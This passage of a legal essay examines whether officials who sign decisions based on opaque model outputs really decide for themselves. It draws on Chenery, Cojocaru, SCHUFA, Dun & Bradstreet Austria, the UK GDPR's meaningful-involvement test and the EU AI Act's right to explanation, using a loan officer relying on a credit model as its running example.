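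The Court was partly protecting Congress's choice of decision-maker. If judges upheld the order on a ground that the Commission had never considered, they would be making a policy judgement that Congress had given to the Commission. The rule therefore does not cover every kind of decision. An appeal court can uphold a lower court's correct result despite a wrong reason, because the appeal judges have the authority to supply the right one. *Chenery* also does not apply to legislation. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress did not state.

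Justice Black and two colleagues dissented. The managers had paid $328,346.89 for shares that would have had a book value of $1,162,431.90 under the plan, and Black thought the Commission's objection to this was already clear. He complained that the Court was only asking for more words. He was partly right, since the Commission reconsidered the case and again ruled against the managers, this time drawing on its experience, and the US Supreme Court upheld the result in 1947. But the second ruling did more than add words, because the Commission had now made the judgement that its lawyers had earlier made for it.

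*Chenery* applies to the grounds in the agency's record, which may not be the official's actual reasons. If the officer writes "high debt and short job history", a court will normally judge the refusal on those grounds, even if she signed only because the model returned "refuse". American courts seldom question officials about what they were thinking. They can reject a plainly made-up reason, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it found that the Secretary of Commerce's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. But an officer who sincerely misreports her reason leaves no evidence of contrivance for a court to find.

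British courts also distrust reasons given after a decision. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that British officials have no general duty to give reasons, though some decisions require them. For example, a Home Secretary who sets a prisoner's minimum term must show "how his mind is working". An official who had to give reasons when making the decision cannot ordinarily change or expand them later, especially if no record from the time supports the new version. The concern is that even an honest official may tailor her account to the challenge she faces.

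Courts are sometimes more willing to accept later reasons when an official gave none at first. Sales thinks this leniency should in principle extend to automated decisions, because requiring a system to give reasons immediately might slow it down. He adds that judges should be careful with later reasons when the responsible official cannot explain the output herself. Accepting later reasons may be sensible when deciding whether a refusal should stand, but it does not make the decision the official's own, because those reasons come too late to influence her.

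### The official's own mind

A judge can also sign reasons that someone else wrote, as in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2013. The trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for brain damage that Monica Cojocaru's son suffered during his birth, and awarded $4 million. The judge had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's written submissions without acknowledgement. An appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions.

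The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously reversed that order. According to the summary in its *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013), copying matters only as evidence of how the judge decided. A court should set a judgment aside if the copying would persuade a reasonable person that the judge had not considered the case independently and impartially. Acknowledging the source would not show that he had, since a judge can credit an author without thinking about the passage. Courts presume that judges do their job, and rebutting that presumption takes strong evidence. This judge had rejected some of the family's main arguments and changed the damages they asked for, so the Court was satisfied that he had considered the case independently.

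The judge had also made serious mistakes. The Court dismissed the claims against everyone except one doctor, who had not adequately warned Cojocaru about the risks of a vaginal birth. For several defendants, nothing showed that the alleged negligence had caused the injury. The Court regarded the missing analysis of causation as an error in the substance of the judge's reasons, not as a sign that he hadn't thought about them. It therefore treated the judgment as his own even where it was wrong. A sceptic might say that the mistakes were evidence of uncritical copying, because a judge who was testing the family's arguments might have noticed them.

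A judge who rejects part of a submission has presumably read it. If the loan officer overrides three of the model's fifty refusals, that is good evidence that she read those three files but weaker evidence that she read the other forty-seven. The model also gives her only the word "refuse", with no argument to assess, whereas the judge could consider each ground in the family's submissions and decide whether he agreed. A judge who pasted in a chatbot's draft would be somewhere in between. He could assess the draft's arguments and decide the case on them, even if they had not produced the chatbot's conclusion. But if he adopted the conclusion first and used the draft to defend it, the text of his judgment might be identical.

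English judges have been less tolerant of copying. A comment on Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) quotes Stephen Sedley's opinion in *Crinion v. IG Markets*, where a trial judge had also pasted in one side's submissions. Sedley called the practice unacceptable even if the copied text reflected what the judge thought, because the main purpose of a reasoned judgment is to tell the losing side why it lost. On this view, a judge who made his own decision can still fail to explain it properly to the losing side.

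Officials who are not judges must exercise their own judgement too. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. He also cites *H Lavender & Son v. Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), in which the housing minister refused permission for a gravel pit because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official may take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. Sales suggests that an official could likewise use an automated system lawfully if she can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

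English courts also object when an official follows a policy so rigidly that she will not listen to anyone who might be an exception. The officer's refusal of the newly qualified doctor for the sake of consistency may therefore have been unlawful, even if it expressed her judgement. Under a 1962 ruling that Sales quotes, public bodies may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". But he notes that courts increasingly see value in policies that officials apply consistently and with suitable exceptions.

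### When the score is the decision

The European Union's Court of Justice took a different approach in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender in Germany had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to find out how the agency had reached the score, because the lender would not know and the agency would not have to tell her.

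Like the output-swap test, this concerns how far the outcome depends on the output. The German court that referred the case reported that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. But frequent agreement does not prove dependence, because competent officers may agree with a good model nearly every time after judging each file themselves. A court would need further evidence, such as an experiment with swapped outputs, to distinguish these officers from those who follow the score.

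The UK GDPR includes a test of human involvement. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, so a signature is not enough. The article does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying kinds of case in which there is or isn't meaningful involvement. Whether the law treats an officer as having taken part in her own decision could therefore depend partly on those regulations.

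The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old rules generally banned solely automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, while the new ones allow them if safeguards are in place. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data. Guidance from the regulator, the ICO, titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, confirms that the rules apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

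Under this threshold, the officer may be involved enough that the safeguards no longer apply if she reads the application and is free to override the model. If she knows nothing about the list of postcodes, the applicant has then lost some protection without gaining a decision-maker who understands the model.

### Duties to explain

The Court of Justice returned to credit scores in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court held that this meant an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be intelligible, so a complex formula would not meet the requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed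 the result.

The word "actually" rules out a merely plausible account, and a customer can assess an intelligible explanation more easily than a formula. In both respects the judgment is close to the reconstruction requirement. It may require less completeness, because the Court might accept a single true counterfactual that leaves out some of the grounds. The duty also exists for the customer's benefit, and an explanation that reaches her after the refusal can help her contest it even if it helped no one to decide.

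Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is more relevant to an officer who signs, because it covers decisions that people make based on output from certain high-risk systems. It requires organisations using such systems to explain the decision's main elements and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*). To describe that role honestly, an organisation might have to say that the officer would have granted the loan if the model had returned "grant". It could not say this with any confidence unless it had tested its officers.

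Douglas thinks post-hoc methods cannot support such rights. Shapley values and LIME only approximate a complex model's reasoning, so he thinks a right to explanation is feasible only when people can read the model itself. His claim is too strong for a model like F, because a complete list of the smallest changes that would reverse a refusal is post-hoc but exact. The claim is more convincing for models that process letters or X-rays. Douglas also argues that even reliable explanations would not justify automating predictions about what people will do, such as whether they will repay a car loan, because such predictions leave out people's ability to act otherwise.

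Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations that make solely automated decisions to give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The article does not itself require an explanation of why the system reached its output, or specify what the person who intervenes has to know. A human reviewer who sees only the application and the word "refuse" is in the same position as the loan officer.

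An older British duty concerns what an official finds out before deciding. In 1976, the education secretary tried to make the newly elected council in Tameside carry out its predecessor's plan to end selective schooling. The House of Lords ruled against him, and Lord Diplock asked whether he had taken reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* describes this duty of inquiry as a long-recognised part of public law. An officer who relied on F for years without asking what it took into account might be in breach. But the duty requires only reasonable steps, and courts usually let officials judge how much inquiry is enough.

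Sales proposes something more specific for automated systems. Drawing on work by Marion Oswald, he suggests that courts should examine whether the official considered four things:

- whether the inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurate the system is in actual use
- how important the factors outside the system are
- how uncertain the causal relationship is between the inputs and the prediction

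The first would require the officer to think about postcodes before she signed. If courts adopted it, English law would come close to requiring that an official know the value-laden grounds she relies on. But she could satisfy it by studying the model in general, without learning which of its grounds applied to a particular applicant.

### Whether a black box can give reasons

Scholars disagree about whether an opaque system could itself satisfy a duty to give reasons. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue that it could. They reply to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, the reasons an official actually considered. Sarid and Ben-Zvi do not regard people as black boxes in this respect, since anyone can ask an official for her reasons and scrutinise her answer.

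Slosser and Olsen reply that an official's mind is a black box, and that her motives may have nothing to do with what legally justifies her decision. When she explains the decision, she has to reconstruct the institution's reasons, whatever her own were. They see no further objection if a machine can give justifying reasons as good as a person's, and they suggest judging its explanations by something like a Turing test. They add that people often invent explanations for what they did, which is one of the main reasons legal systems made decisions explainable and reviewable.

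Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four functions of giving reasons in law: it improves decisions, supports due process, acknowledges human agency and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons acknowledges the agency of both sides, because it treats the applicant as someone entitled to an answer, and an official who acts for reasons is exercising her own judgement. Machine explanations do badly at the first three functions, which depend on influencing a human decision-maker. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry that they do very well at the fourth, because a persuasive explanation can make people accept a decision even if the explanation is false.

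*Cojocaru* supports their view that reasons are partly evidence that a person judged. In the paragraphs that Slaw reproduces, the Canadian court records that both sides agreed the judge's reasons, on their face, explained his decision. The court still considered the complaint about copying and asked whether he had put his mind to the issues, which would have been unnecessary if only the quality of the reasons mattered.

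*Chenery* is harder to classify. Slosser and Olsen could accept it, because a lawyer's argument in court is not the Commission's own reason until the Commission adopts it. But they would need to explain how an institution adopts a reason. If the loan scheme's board studied F and approved it as policy, a refusal under F would have an institutional reason, though perhaps a bad one. If a language model wrote a new justification for every refusal and nobody read them, it would be hard to say the scheme had adopted any of them, however good they were.

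However, reasons are not the only evidence that someone has exercised judgement. Jurors generally give none, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that deliberation restrains their judgement instead. Written reasons are also not very strong evidence, because courts largely presume that the person who signed them thought about the decision. That presumption is less safe now that people can produce well-argued reasons without spending hours writing them.

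### An officer who would pass

Suppose three officers in the government scheme each refuse a loan to the applicant with all three facts. The first signs without opening the file. The second reads it and sincerely records the debt and job history as her reasons, but would have granted the loan if the model had returned "grant". The third would have refused the loan whatever the model returned. For the *SCHUFA* test, suppose also that an outside agency runs F.

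| Legal test | Signs unread | Reads, but follows the output | Decides for her own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chenery*: grounds in the record | Passes if the record contains good reasons | Passes | Passes |
| *Cojocaru*: her own mind | Fails, if someone can prove it | Probably passes | Passes |
| *SCHUFA*: strong reliance on a score | The output is the decision | The output is the decision, if officers usually act this way | The decision is hers |
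| Article 22A: meaningful involvement | Solely automated | Unclear | Human decision |

The second officer is the difficult case. The reconstruction requirement applies to her because the outcome rested on the model's grounds and she does not know that they included a postcode. Yet her file contains good reasons that she did consider, so a court that looked only at the file would have no reason to doubt that she had decided. Of the four tests, *SCHUFA* is the most likely to expose her reliance on the model, through her office's habits rather than anything she wrote.

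Courts could learn more if agencies kept records about their systems as well as their decisions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems to a set standard. An audit of F that varied the postcode would reveal the list, and the officer could read about it before she handled any applications. If the audit also tested how officers respond to swapped outputs, a court could see how often they follow the model after reading the file.
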